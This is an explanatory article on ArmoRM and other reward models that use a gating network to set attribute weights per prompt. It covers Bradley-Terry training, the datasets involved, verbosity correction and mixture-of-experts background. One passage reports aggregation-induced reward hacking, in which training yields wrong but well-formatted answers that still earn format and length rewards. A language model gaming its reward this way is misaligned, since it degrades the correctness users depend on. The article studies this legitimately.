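# Reward models that weight their attributes by prompt

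## Why a reward model might weigh attributes differently for each prompt

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a candidate response to a prompt. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a language model. Most reward models output the score directly. Others score the response on several named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, and then take a weighted sum. The weights are usually constants, but in a few of these models a second, much smaller network, called the gating network or gate, sets them based on the prompt. Safety can then count for a great deal on one prompt and almost nothing on the next. The best-documented of these models is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

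### Reward models and preference pairs

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or employ enough people to grade every response a language model produces during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way around both problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

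Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use it to train the language model. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of response that scored well. A simpler variant samples several responses per prompt and fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring one. Both variants pass the reward model's mistakes on to the language model. For example, if the reward model scores longer responses higher regardless of content, the language model becomes long-winded.

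Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these pairs for the chat models it described in *Llama 2* (2023). The labels are noisy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and the raw judgements agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

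To learn from such pairs, a reward model needs a rule that links its numbers to people's choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, a logistic function of the difference in reward $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

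Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if they preferred the first response and 1.31 if they preferred the second. The second loss is about four times as large and changes the model's parameters more.

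The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to that prompt changes nothing. As Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024), this means that a response with a reward of 4 to one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 to another.

### What a single label leaves out

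A preference pair records only which response won. Some datasets start out as grades, which developers then convert into pairs. The ArmoRM paper criticizes this conversion because, for example, a pair graded 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair graded 2 and 3, even though the first has a clear winner and the second might easily have gone the other way.

Pairwise comparisons can also record how strong each preference is, which improves a reward model slightly if the loss uses it well. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* marked whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with and without these marks and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. The model trained with the ordinary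 Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the marks, reached 91.5% accuracy. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised accuracy to 92.7%. Requiring a bigger gap in reward for stronger preferences, which Meta had found useful for Llama 2, left it at 91.5%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as compressing many qualities into one scalar, with a label that does not show which quality decided the preference. The model then has to rely on patterns across the whole dataset. If the better responses mostly happen to be detailed or polite, the model rewards detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where they are irrelevant.

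Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *HelpSteer* that existing datasets did not specify what made one response more helpful than another, so models could learn to prefer long answers for their length. To address this, they had about 200 people grade some 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With a separate grade for verbosity, the model can account for length without treating it as quality.

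In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rather than human annotators grade about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They separated the grades to make grading less ambiguous. A reward model trained on the separate grades and other public data averaged 71.0% accuracy on four sets of human preferences, compared with 69.9% for the same recipe with a single overall grade. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt side by side when it gave the separate grades, but only one response at a time when it gave the overall grade.

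### From several scores to one number

Grades on five separate attributes do not by themselves rank responses. Suppose *HelpSteer2*'s annotators, who grade from 0 to 4, gave one response 4 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and another response 3, 3 and 4. The first is more helpful and the second more correct, so which is better depends on how much helpfulness is worth relative to correctness. The grades have to be combined for training because both the optimisation algorithm and the Bradley-Terry formula work on a single reward.

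The plain solution is a weighted sum. With attribute scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, r_i(x,y)$$

Under fixed weighting, the $w_i$ are the same for every prompt, whether they are set by hand or learned. Cui and colleagues weighted their four aspects equally for one of their reward models by averaging them. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, and left out complexity and verbosity. They chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts.

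With those weights, the first response above scores 6.0 and the second 6.15, so the more correct one wins. Equal weights produce a tie, and swapping the weights of helpfulness and correctness makes the first response win, 6.3 to 6.15. Coherence doesn't affect the comparison because both responses got a 4 for it, so it cancels out of the difference whatever its weight. The choice of weights can change which response wins only when each response scores higher than the other on at least one attribute.

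### Letting the prompt set the weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues consider fixed weights too rigid for the range of prompts people give a language model. They argue that safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, so that unsafe responses rank below safe ones. On a maths problem, safety is less relevant, and the attributes related to helpfulness should determine the ranking. In the formula, $w_i$ therefore becomes $w_i(x)$, a function of the prompt.

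The argument needs one more premise than it may seem to. If two solutions to a maths problem are equally safe and the safety scores show it, then safety cancels out, just as coherence did, and a heavy safety weight does no damage. Trouble starts when the safety score varies on maths problems for no good reason. Here are some invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
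|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, full compliance | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Harmful request, refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Maths problem, correct solution | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Maths problem, wrong solution | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the two weights sum to 1, the refusal beats compliance only when the weight on safety is above 0.54, and the correct solution beats the wrong one only when it is below 0.5. No fixed weight gets both right, but a gate could by putting 0.8 on safety for the first prompt and 0.1 for the second. A fixed weight could also get both right if all harmless solutions received the same safety score. The benefit of a gate therefore depends on how noisy the attribute scores are and how often the noise conflicts with the attribute that should decide.

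Safety is the striking case, but the value of other attributes also depends on the prompt. *HelpSteer* gives the example of creativity and humour, which can improve a story, add nothing to a text-classification task and may count against a reply in a formal business setting. Even when the attribute scores are accurate, the weights should change, because the same quality is worth more in one task than in another. In this sense, the maths example is the weaker of the two arguments for a gate. Wang, Wang and colleagues give the similar example of knowledge-intensive questions, where factual accuracy matters far more than politeness. They add that people can rarely specify such weights in advance for open-ended tasks, or keep them consistent from one example to the next. That is a reason to learn the weights from data, though they propose a reward model that writes a critique before it judges.

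Practitioners weighted attributes differently across prompts before anyone trained a gate to do it. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2 because the two aims sometimes conflict. On Meta's own helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. A hand-written rule used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as one that might elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. The rule therefore gave each score either all the weight or none, depending partly on the prompt's tag. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate helpfulness and safety models. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o assigns a weight to each grading criterion for each question before training starts.

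### The case for leaving the weights alone

Fixed weights are easy to inspect. For ArmoRM's 19 attributes, they would be a single list of 19 numbers. A gate produces a different list for every prompt, so an inspector has to choose which prompts to check and could miss the ones where the weights are bad. A bad fixed weight also affects every prompt, so it tends to show up in average results. A gate might weight safety badly only on some unusual kind of risky prompt, which would barely change an average over thousands of pairs.

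The main selling point of the ArmoRM paper is interpretability, which comes from having named attributes rather than from the gate. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward that breaks down into 40% helpfulness and 60% length, which would expose a bias towards long answers. A fixed weighted sum breaks down in the same way and is simpler, so interpretability doesn't settle the case for a gate either.

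Some evidence also suggests that fixed weights do well. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues fitted one linear formula, with the same coefficients for every prompt, that predicts helpfulness from the other four attributes. It accounted for 73% of the variance. Prompt-dependent weights could improve on this formula only by explaining some of the remaining 27%, which also includes annotator noise and the effects of qualities that nobody rated. The dataset has no safety attribute, so this result doesn't apply to conflicts between safety and helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2*, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so shifting weight from one to the other rarely changes a ranking.

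A reward model may not even need a weighted sum of attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares a model trained on all five attributes with one trained on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench, scoring 93.0% against 92.4%. The paper notes that using a single attribute avoids conflicting objectives and the need for weights.

More recent work on training with several rewards supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *SAVeR²* (2026) tried various ratios for the non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness terms of a safety reward and kept 1:1:1, which gave the best safety results on two benchmarks. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared equal fixed weights with two schemes that change the weights during training, one favouring the attribute that scores lowest and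 the other the attribute that is improving fastest. The trained models averaged 78.92 out of 100 with fixed weights and 78.94 and 78.74 with the changing weights, a negligible difference. However, neither scheme takes the prompt into account, so the result is stronger evidence against changing weights in general than against a gate.

The same work also found that when the reward was a fixed sum of accuracy, format and length, training could settle on responses that were wrong but well formatted and of the right length, which receive two of the three rewards. A gate only partly prevents this, because any sum with positive weights on format and length still gives some reward to a wrong answer.

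One remaining question is whether weights that change with the prompt predict human preferences better than fixed weights do, when both use the same attribute scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that their prompt-dependent weights do. Another is whether the learned weights follow sensible priorities, such as putting safety first on a prompt that invites harm. Better accuracy does not guarantee sensible priorities, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how the final rewards compare, and a gate can rank the right response higher by weighting the wrong attribute.

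## How attribute scores are prepared before they are weighted

A gate can only reweight the attribute scores it receives, so flaws in the scores limit what any weighting can achieve. In ArmoRM, the scores come from a training stage that Wang and colleagues finish before they train the gate.

### Nineteen scores from a frozen model

ArmoRM's backbone, the large language model it is built on, is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The backbone processes the prompt followed by the response as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. ArmoRM scores the response from the last token's hidden state in the final layer, which can reflect the whole prompt and response because a token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it. This hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, according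 to the configuration file that RLHFlow, the project behind ArmoRM, released with the model.

A head is a small output layer that computes one score from these features. ArmoRM has 19 heads, one per attribute, and each is just a list of 4,096 coefficients. If $f(x,y)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $u_i$ holds the coefficients for attribute $i$, the score is

$$r_i(x,y) = u_i^\top f(x,y)$$

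Wang and colleagues fit the coefficients by ordinary linear regression, minimising the squared difference between the predicted score and the grade in the data. The regression uses each response's grade directly, so it doesn't need pairs of responses. It also puts responses to different prompts on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not.

Reward models trained on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 already had this kind of output layer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained the backbone along with this layer, whereas ArmoRM's backbone stays frozen (its parameters don't change during training). Freezing the backbone means this stage needs very little compute. The ArmoRM team ran the backbone over the data, saved the features and fitted all 77,824 coefficients on a CPU.

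A head can pick up a quality only if some weighted sum of the backbone's existing features tracks it, so the choice of backbone is important. Wang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues had already trained from Llama-3, rather than plain Llama-3, so the features came from a network that had learned to predict preferences.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* finds that attribute regression often performs poorly because high-quality grades are scarce, so it trains the attribute scores together with a Bradley-Terry reward, which learns from preference data, on shared features. The HelpSteer2 results show how much the grades can matter. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% accuracy on RewardBench's main categories, but only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes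 and is the version ArmoRM uses. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response, compared with one for HelpSteer, but its responses also came from stronger models.

### Merging eight datasets

The 19 attributes come from the following datasets:

| Dataset | Graded examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
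| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability (all for code) |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | is safe (true or false) |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | a single score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a judge model's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

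Only the BeaverTails attribute is about safety.

The datasets use different grading scales. HelpSteer's grades run from 0 to 4, and UltraFeedback's overall score from 1 to 10. Without a common scale, a weight of 0.2 would mean something different for each attribute, so Wang and colleagues map all grades linearly to between 0 and 1, with true as 1 and false as 0. In the model's documentation, they convert a predicted score back to a HelpSteer grade by multiplying it by 5 and subtracting 0.5. A HelpSteer grade of 0 therefore corresponds to 0.1 and a grade of 4 to 0.9, which puts each of the five grades in the middle of one fifth of the range.

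The documentation also includes a worked example. Asked for synonyms for "beautiful", a model had replied with a bare list of words, some of them adverbs and some repeated. Here are the grades from the HelpSteer annotation, ArmoRM's predictions converted to the same scale, and the average grade for each attribute in HelpSteer:

| Attribute | Actual grade | ArmoRM's prediction | HelpSteer average |
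|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 | 1.53 |

All five predicted scores are within a quarter of a point of the average. One response is weak evidence of a pattern, but least squares generally produces scores that vary less around the average than the grades do when the features explain only part of a grade.

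Several attributes are near-duplicates. Helpfulness appears in both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues considered the overlap but kept the attributes separate because human annotators had graded HelpSteer and GPT-4 had graded UltraFeedback, with different instructions. This was reasonable, since the HelpSteer team had found GPT-4's grades hard to trust without human validation, and merging similar attributes would have hidden any disagreement between the judges.

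No response has all 19 grades. A HelpSteer response has five, and a BeaverTails response has only one. Wang and colleagues leave missing grades out of the loss, because filling them in with zeros would teach the heads that ungraded responses are bad. The backbone is frozen, so the heads share no trainable parameters and the loss splits into 19 separate regressions. The safety head is therefore trained only on the 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, and UltraFeedback's 240,000 have no effect on it.

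Once trained, however, every head scores every response. The code-readability head scores poems, and the safety head scores maths solutions, even though its training data deliberately includes offensive content to show which responses are safe. The scores for such responses are extrapolations, and the first stage doesn't prevent them from varying for no good reason, as the safety scores did in the earlier maths example.

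### The verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues report, without figures, that most of the attribute scores correlate strongly with verbosity. The gate cannot cancel this out because its weights cannot be negative. If every score tends to rise with verbosity, any positively weighted sum of them does too.

They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each attribute score before weighting:

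$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_v$$

Here $r_v$ is the score from HelpSteer's verbosity head. HelpSteer defines verbosity as the amount of detail in a response, so the correction uses a predicted human judgement rather than a word count. Each attribute has its own $\lambda_i$, chosen so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

For the usual Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, there is a formula for $\lambda_i$. The correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and

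$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i r_v,\, r_v) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_v) - \lambda_i \mathrm{Var}(r_v)$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_v)} = \rho_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the two scores before the correction and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations. This is the slope of the line that best predicts the attribute score from the verbosity score.

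Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.1, verbosity has a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012 and the variance of verbosity is 0.04, so $\lambda$ is 0.012 / 0.04 = 0.3. If one response has a helpfulness of 0.70 and a verbosity of 0.6, and another has 0.66 and 0.4, the correction lowers the first's helpfulness to 0.52 and the second's to 0.54, so the less verbose response now scores higher. The correction also reduces the standard deviation of helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.08, because it removes the variation that verbosity predicts.

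ArmoRM instead uses Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is less sensitive to extreme scores, but there is no equivalent formula for $\lambda_i$, so finding the right value takes a numerical search. As $\lambda_i$ grows, the correlation stays the same until two responses swap ranks, and then it drops, because the more verbose response always moves below the less verbose one. Since the correlation never rises, repeatedly halving an interval can locate the point where it crosses zero.

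The reference dataset is UltraFeedback, and the correlation with verbosity is zero only there. On other data, the same $\lambda_i$ may subtract too much or too little. For example, in human grades, verbosity has a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness in HelpSteer but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2. By the Pearson formula, $\lambda$ would be 0.27 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Using HelpSteer's value on HelpSteer2 would change the correlation from 0.06 to about −0.10, so the adjusted score would penalize verbose responses instead of slightly favoring them.

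The adjustment has further limits even on UltraFeedback. The correlation is computed across responses to many prompts, while a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. If annotators value detail in explanations and dislike it in one-line answers, an overall correlation of zero can hide a positive correlation on some prompts and a negative one on others. ArmoRM uses the same $\lambda_i$ for every prompt, so part of its weighting is fixed. Zero correlation with verbosity for each score also does not guarantee zero correlation for the final reward. It would with Pearson correlation and fixed weights, but rank correlation does not have this property, and a gate may put weight on an attribute on exactly those prompts where its score still rises with verbosity.

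Longer responses also deserve some of the credit they get for detail. The HelpSteer paper suggests that people may prefer them because they tend to contain more relevant information. The correction subtracts the same amount for useful detail as for padding.

Because the heads are linear, the correction is equivalent to replacing the coefficients $u_i$ with $u_i - \lambda_i u_v$. It can also give verbosity a negative effective coefficient, the multiplier that finally applies to its raw score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a method that instead removes directions correlated with length from a reward model's internal features. The paper notes that explicit length penalties work only for biases that developers can measure precisely. ArmoRM can correct for verbosity because HelpSteer grades it, but has no head for formatting or a confident tone.

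Limited evidence from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, fits this picture. Nadaf tested ArmoRM on pairs of responses that differed in one superficial respect. Length had almost no effect on ArmoRM's scores (effect size −0.02), but confident wording (2.40) and heavier formatting (0.91) raised them. The test used only three pairs for length and two for each of the others, so these results are little more than a reason to test further.

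### What reaches the gate

The corrected scores still overlap, because the verbosity correction removes only the overlap that comes through verbosity. In HelpSteer's human grades, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, and accurate heads should reproduce much of this correlation. Nadaf worked out which direction in ArmoRM's features corresponds to each of four qualities, then measured the angles between the directions. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and 1 identical ones. This overlap makes it harder to read a weight as the importance of one quality.

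Nadaf also compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a reward model with a single output. For each quality, Nadaf listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the reward. The lists for different qualities overlapped by 43–67% in ArmoRM and 82–100% in Skywork-Reward. Nadaf presents this as a difference between multi-attribute and single-score models. But fitting ArmoRM's heads left its backbone unchanged, and that backbone was a single-score model, so the gap may come from the two backbones' earlier training.

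The scores also differ in spread, because mapping grades to the same range does not make them vary equally. On ArmoRM's scale, the standard deviation of HelpSteer's grades is about 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.15 for coherence. For a true-or-false safety label, it is 0.5 if half the responses are safe. The predicted scores vary less than the grades, and the reduction differs between heads. A weight of 0.1 on a safety difference of 0.4 moves the reward as much as a weight of 0.4 on a coherence difference of 0.1, so a small weight on safety does not necessarily mean that safety has little effect on the reward.

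The BeaverTails head is the main measure of safety. Other heads may respond to harmful content indirectly, because the backbone's features carry information about it. Before it had any attribute heads, the backbone was a Bradley-Terry reward model that judged 87.8% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. But an inspector can recognise from the weights that a gate puts safety first only if the gate gives the BeaverTails head a large weight.

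The safety label is either true or false, so regression on these 0s and 1s estimates how likely a response is to count as safe. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates doubt rather than moderate harm. A mildly rude reply and detailed instructions for a serious crime can both score close to 0 if both clearly count as unsafe. The verbosity correction also adjusts this score, using a $\lambda$ fitted on UltraFeedback, a dataset with no safety grades.

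## How the gating network turns a prompt into weights

ArmoRM's gate takes a single hidden state from the backbone and produces 19 weights, one for each corrected attribute score. Its capabilities depend mostly on which hidden state it takes and how it turns its outputs into weights.

### From the end of the prompt to 19 weights

ArmoRM scores a response by running the backbone once over the prompt followed by the response. The heads use the final-layer hidden state at the end of the response, and the gate uses the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, at the marker that closes the user's turn. In a longer conversation, this is the last such marker before the response being scored, so the prompt includes all the earlier turns.

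Wang and colleagues point out that getting this hidden state takes no extra computation. In a model like Llama-3, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at the end of the prompt is therefore the same whatever response follows, and the backbone already computes it when processing the response. Only the gate adds computation. With the 4,096-number hidden states in RLHFlow's configuration, the gate has about 6.3 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the backbone's 8 billion, and it runs once per response rather than once per token.

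The final-layer state at the end of the prompt takes no extra computation to get, but it may not be the best input for the gating network. Dong and colleagues trained the backbone as a reward model, taking the reward from the end of each response. That training did not directly use the state at the end of the prompt, so any information it holds about the kind of request is a by-product.

Because the response comes after the marker, nothing in it can affect the gate's input. Two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights, and the difference between their rewards is

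$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} w_i(x)\,\big(r_i'(x,y_1) - r_i'(x,y_2)\big)$$

Both responses in a comparison get the same weights, so an inspector can split the result into one term per attribute. This would not work if the weights differed, since a response could win just by getting more favourable weights.

Inside the gate, the 4,096 numbers go to a layer of 1,024 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. This function is called a ReLU. Two more layers of 1,024 units do the same with the previous layer's outputs. A last layer, without the ReLU, produces 19 numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns them into weights:

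$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to 1. The weights depend only on the gaps between the outputs, because $w_i / w_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. If one output is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than another, its weight is three times as large. By default, ArmoRM's gate divides the outputs by 10 before the softmax, so the same ratio takes a gap of about 11. The gate can reach any ratio by producing larger gaps between outputs, but the division keeps the weights close to equal early in training.

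### Three attributes and two responses

Suppose a user asks for something risky. Response A complies, and response B gives a more limited but much safer answer. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented example has three attributes and no verbosity correction:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With fixed weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A gets 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.66 and B gets 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.62, so the riskier response scores higher.

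Now suppose that a gate outputs 0, 0 and ln 3 for this prompt. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 3, which sum to 5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A's reward falls to 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.43, B's rises to 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.76, and B wins. Multiplying each weight by A's lead on that attribute shows where the change comes from:

| Attribute | A's lead over B | Contribution, fixed weights | Contribution, gated weights |
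|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.30 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Correctness | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Safety | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.42 |
| Total | | +0.04 | −0.33 |

Since the weights sum to 1, the extra weight on safety comes from the other two attributes, whose contributions halve while safety's triples. If helpfulness and correctness share the remaining weight equally, B scores higher whenever safety's weight is above about 0.24.

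A gate with three equal outputs would give each attribute a third of the weight, and B would already win by 0.67 to 0.58. Suppose instead that there were 19 heads, of which nine gave the helpfulness scores above, nine gave the correctness scores and one gave the safety scores. Equal outputs would then put only 1/19, or about 5%, of the weight on safety, and A would win by 0.74 to 0.57. To give the safety head a weight of 0.6 and split the rest equally among the other 18, the gate's output for safety would have to be ln 27, or about 3.3, higher than each of the others (33 before the division by 10).

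Many of ArmoRM's heads measure general quality, though they are not exact copies of each other, and only one was trained on safety labels. A quality with several heads can therefore have a large total weight even when each head's weight is small, so the largest single weight may not show what matters most on a prompt.

### Adding the verbosity correction

ArmoRM applies the weights to corrected scores, $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_v$, where $r_v$ is the verbosity score. To find the multiplier on each raw score, substitute this into the weighted sum:

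$$R = \sum_i w_i (r_i - \lambda_i r_v) = \sum_i w_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i w_i \lambda_i\Big) r_v$$

For every attribute except verbosity, the effective coefficient is just the gate's weight $w_i$. Verbosity appears in both sums, so its effective coefficient is

$$c_v = w_v - \sum_i w_i \lambda_i = w_v(1 - \lambda_v) - \sum_{i \neq v} w_i \lambda_i$$

The rule that sets the other $\lambda_i$ gives $\lambda_v = 1$ for verbosity itself, because subtracting less would leave a score that still rises with verbosity. The first term is then zero. If the other $\lambda_i$ are positive, $c_v$ is negative whenever any of those attributes has weight, even though the gate's outputs are never negative. Weight on the verbosity head would only shrink the other coefficients, bringing the two rewards closer together.

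In the example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.2 for correctness and 0.1 for safety, and the gate puts no weight on verbosity. Then $c_v$ is −(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1) = −0.16 with the gated weights, compared with −0.22 with the fixed weights. The penalty on verbosity therefore depends on the prompt, even though each $\lambda_i$ is fixed. It is larger when the gate puts more weight on attributes that track verbosity closely.

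The verbosity penalty can also decide a comparison. If A has a verbosity of 0.7 and B has 0.3, the fixed weights now give A 0.66 − 0.22 × 0.7 = 0.51 and B 0.62 − 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.55. B, the safer response, wins only because it is less verbose. If the refusal were verbose and the harmful instructions terse, the penalty would favor the harmful instructions. The gated weights still give B the higher score, now 0.71 to 0.32, mostly because B is safer.

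A diagram in the ArmoRM paper shows coefficients of 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness, 0 for coherence and complexity, and −0.2 for verbosity. These numbers must be illustrative, because softmax weights sum to 1, so two of them cannot be 0.8 and 0.6, and no weight can be exactly 0. But the negative coefficient on verbosity also appears in the real model. In the model's documentation, Wang and colleagues compute the effective coefficients for the prompt that asks for synonyms for "beautiful". The largest in size is 0.199 for code complexity, even though the prompt doesn't involve code, followed by −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following.

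Coefficients like these don't have to sum to 1 even before the verbosity correction, because ArmoRM's gate also multiplies all 19 weights by a constant learned in training. The constant is the same for every prompt and doesn't change any ranking as long as it is positive.

### From mixtures of experts to fixed scores

Wang and colleagues describe their gate as a mixture of experts, an idea from neural network research of around 1990. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) wanted to avoid the interference that slows learning when a single network handles several different subtasks. They trained several small "expert" networks together with a gate that set how much each expert counted on a given input. ArmoRM's gate uses the same softmax as theirs.

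"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested mixtures of expert networks, weighted by a gating network, on telling four vowels apart. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters, and both kinds classified 90% of the test cases correctly. The experts also divided up the task without labels for the subtasks. Usually two or three experts handled all the cases, and the gate gave the others almost no weight.

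ArmoRM's "experts" are attribute scores from heads that Wang and colleagues fit beforehand and then freeze, rather than networks that learn alongside the gate. Each head keeps scoring the attribute it was trained on, and the gate only sets how much that score counts. A closer precedent is a 1989 system by Hampshire and Waibel, who, as Jacobs and colleagues note, trained each expert separately on a subtask chosen in advance. ArmoRM's weights are readable only because the heads are fixed this way. If the heads kept training on the preference data, the one called "safety" might end up measuring something else.

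Jacobs and colleagues also distinguished between blending the experts' outputs and picking one expert at random, with the gate's weights as the probabilities. When the training error depends only on the blend, each expert learns to cancel the errors the others leave, and the system tends to use many experts on each case. They preferred an error function that makes the experts compete, so that one expert comes to handle each case.

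ArmoRM blends the scores from its attribute heads into a total reward. The heads are frozen and cannot adjust to each other, but the gate that weights them is trained on preference pairs, where only the total reward matters. The gate could therefore raise an attribute's weight because that attribute's score happens to offset another head's mistakes on a certain kind of prompt. This makes a large weight weak evidence that people care about that attribute on those prompts.

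Nowlan and Hinton tested an early version of the prompt-only gate in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, using ten vowels from 75 speakers. The experts got only the two main resonant frequencies of each vowel, and the gate got only the speaker's category (man, woman or child) and frequency range. This mixture misclassified 6.2% of vowels from new speakers, while a single network with all the same information misclassified about 16%. When the gate got only the same frequencies as the experts, the mixture's error was 15.1%, so giving the gate information about the speaker helped a great deal.

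The gate's input also affected what each expert specialized in. The experts divided the vowels by tongue position when the gate received only frequencies, and roughly separated men, women and children when it received the speaker's identity. By the same logic, a gate that receives only the prompt can learn to distinguish kinds of prompts but not kinds of responses.

Most present-day mixtures of experts are instead meant to make models larger without making them proportionally slower. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), a layer inside a language model contains up to thousands of expert networks, and the gate keeps only the few it scores highest. The others get a weight of exactly zero, so the model doesn't need to run them. This allowed a layer with up to 137 billion parameters. ArmoRM doesn't need to skip any of its 19 linear heads, because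 running them all takes almost no compute compared with the backbone.

Freezing the heads also avoids a problem that Shazeer and colleagues had with their gate. It tended to choose the same few experts, because the experts it chose got more training, improved and were then chosen even more often. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty for uneven use. In ArmoRM, a head doesn't improve when the gate gives it more weight, so this feedback loop cannot start. The gate may still concentrate its weight on a few heads if that fits the preference data.

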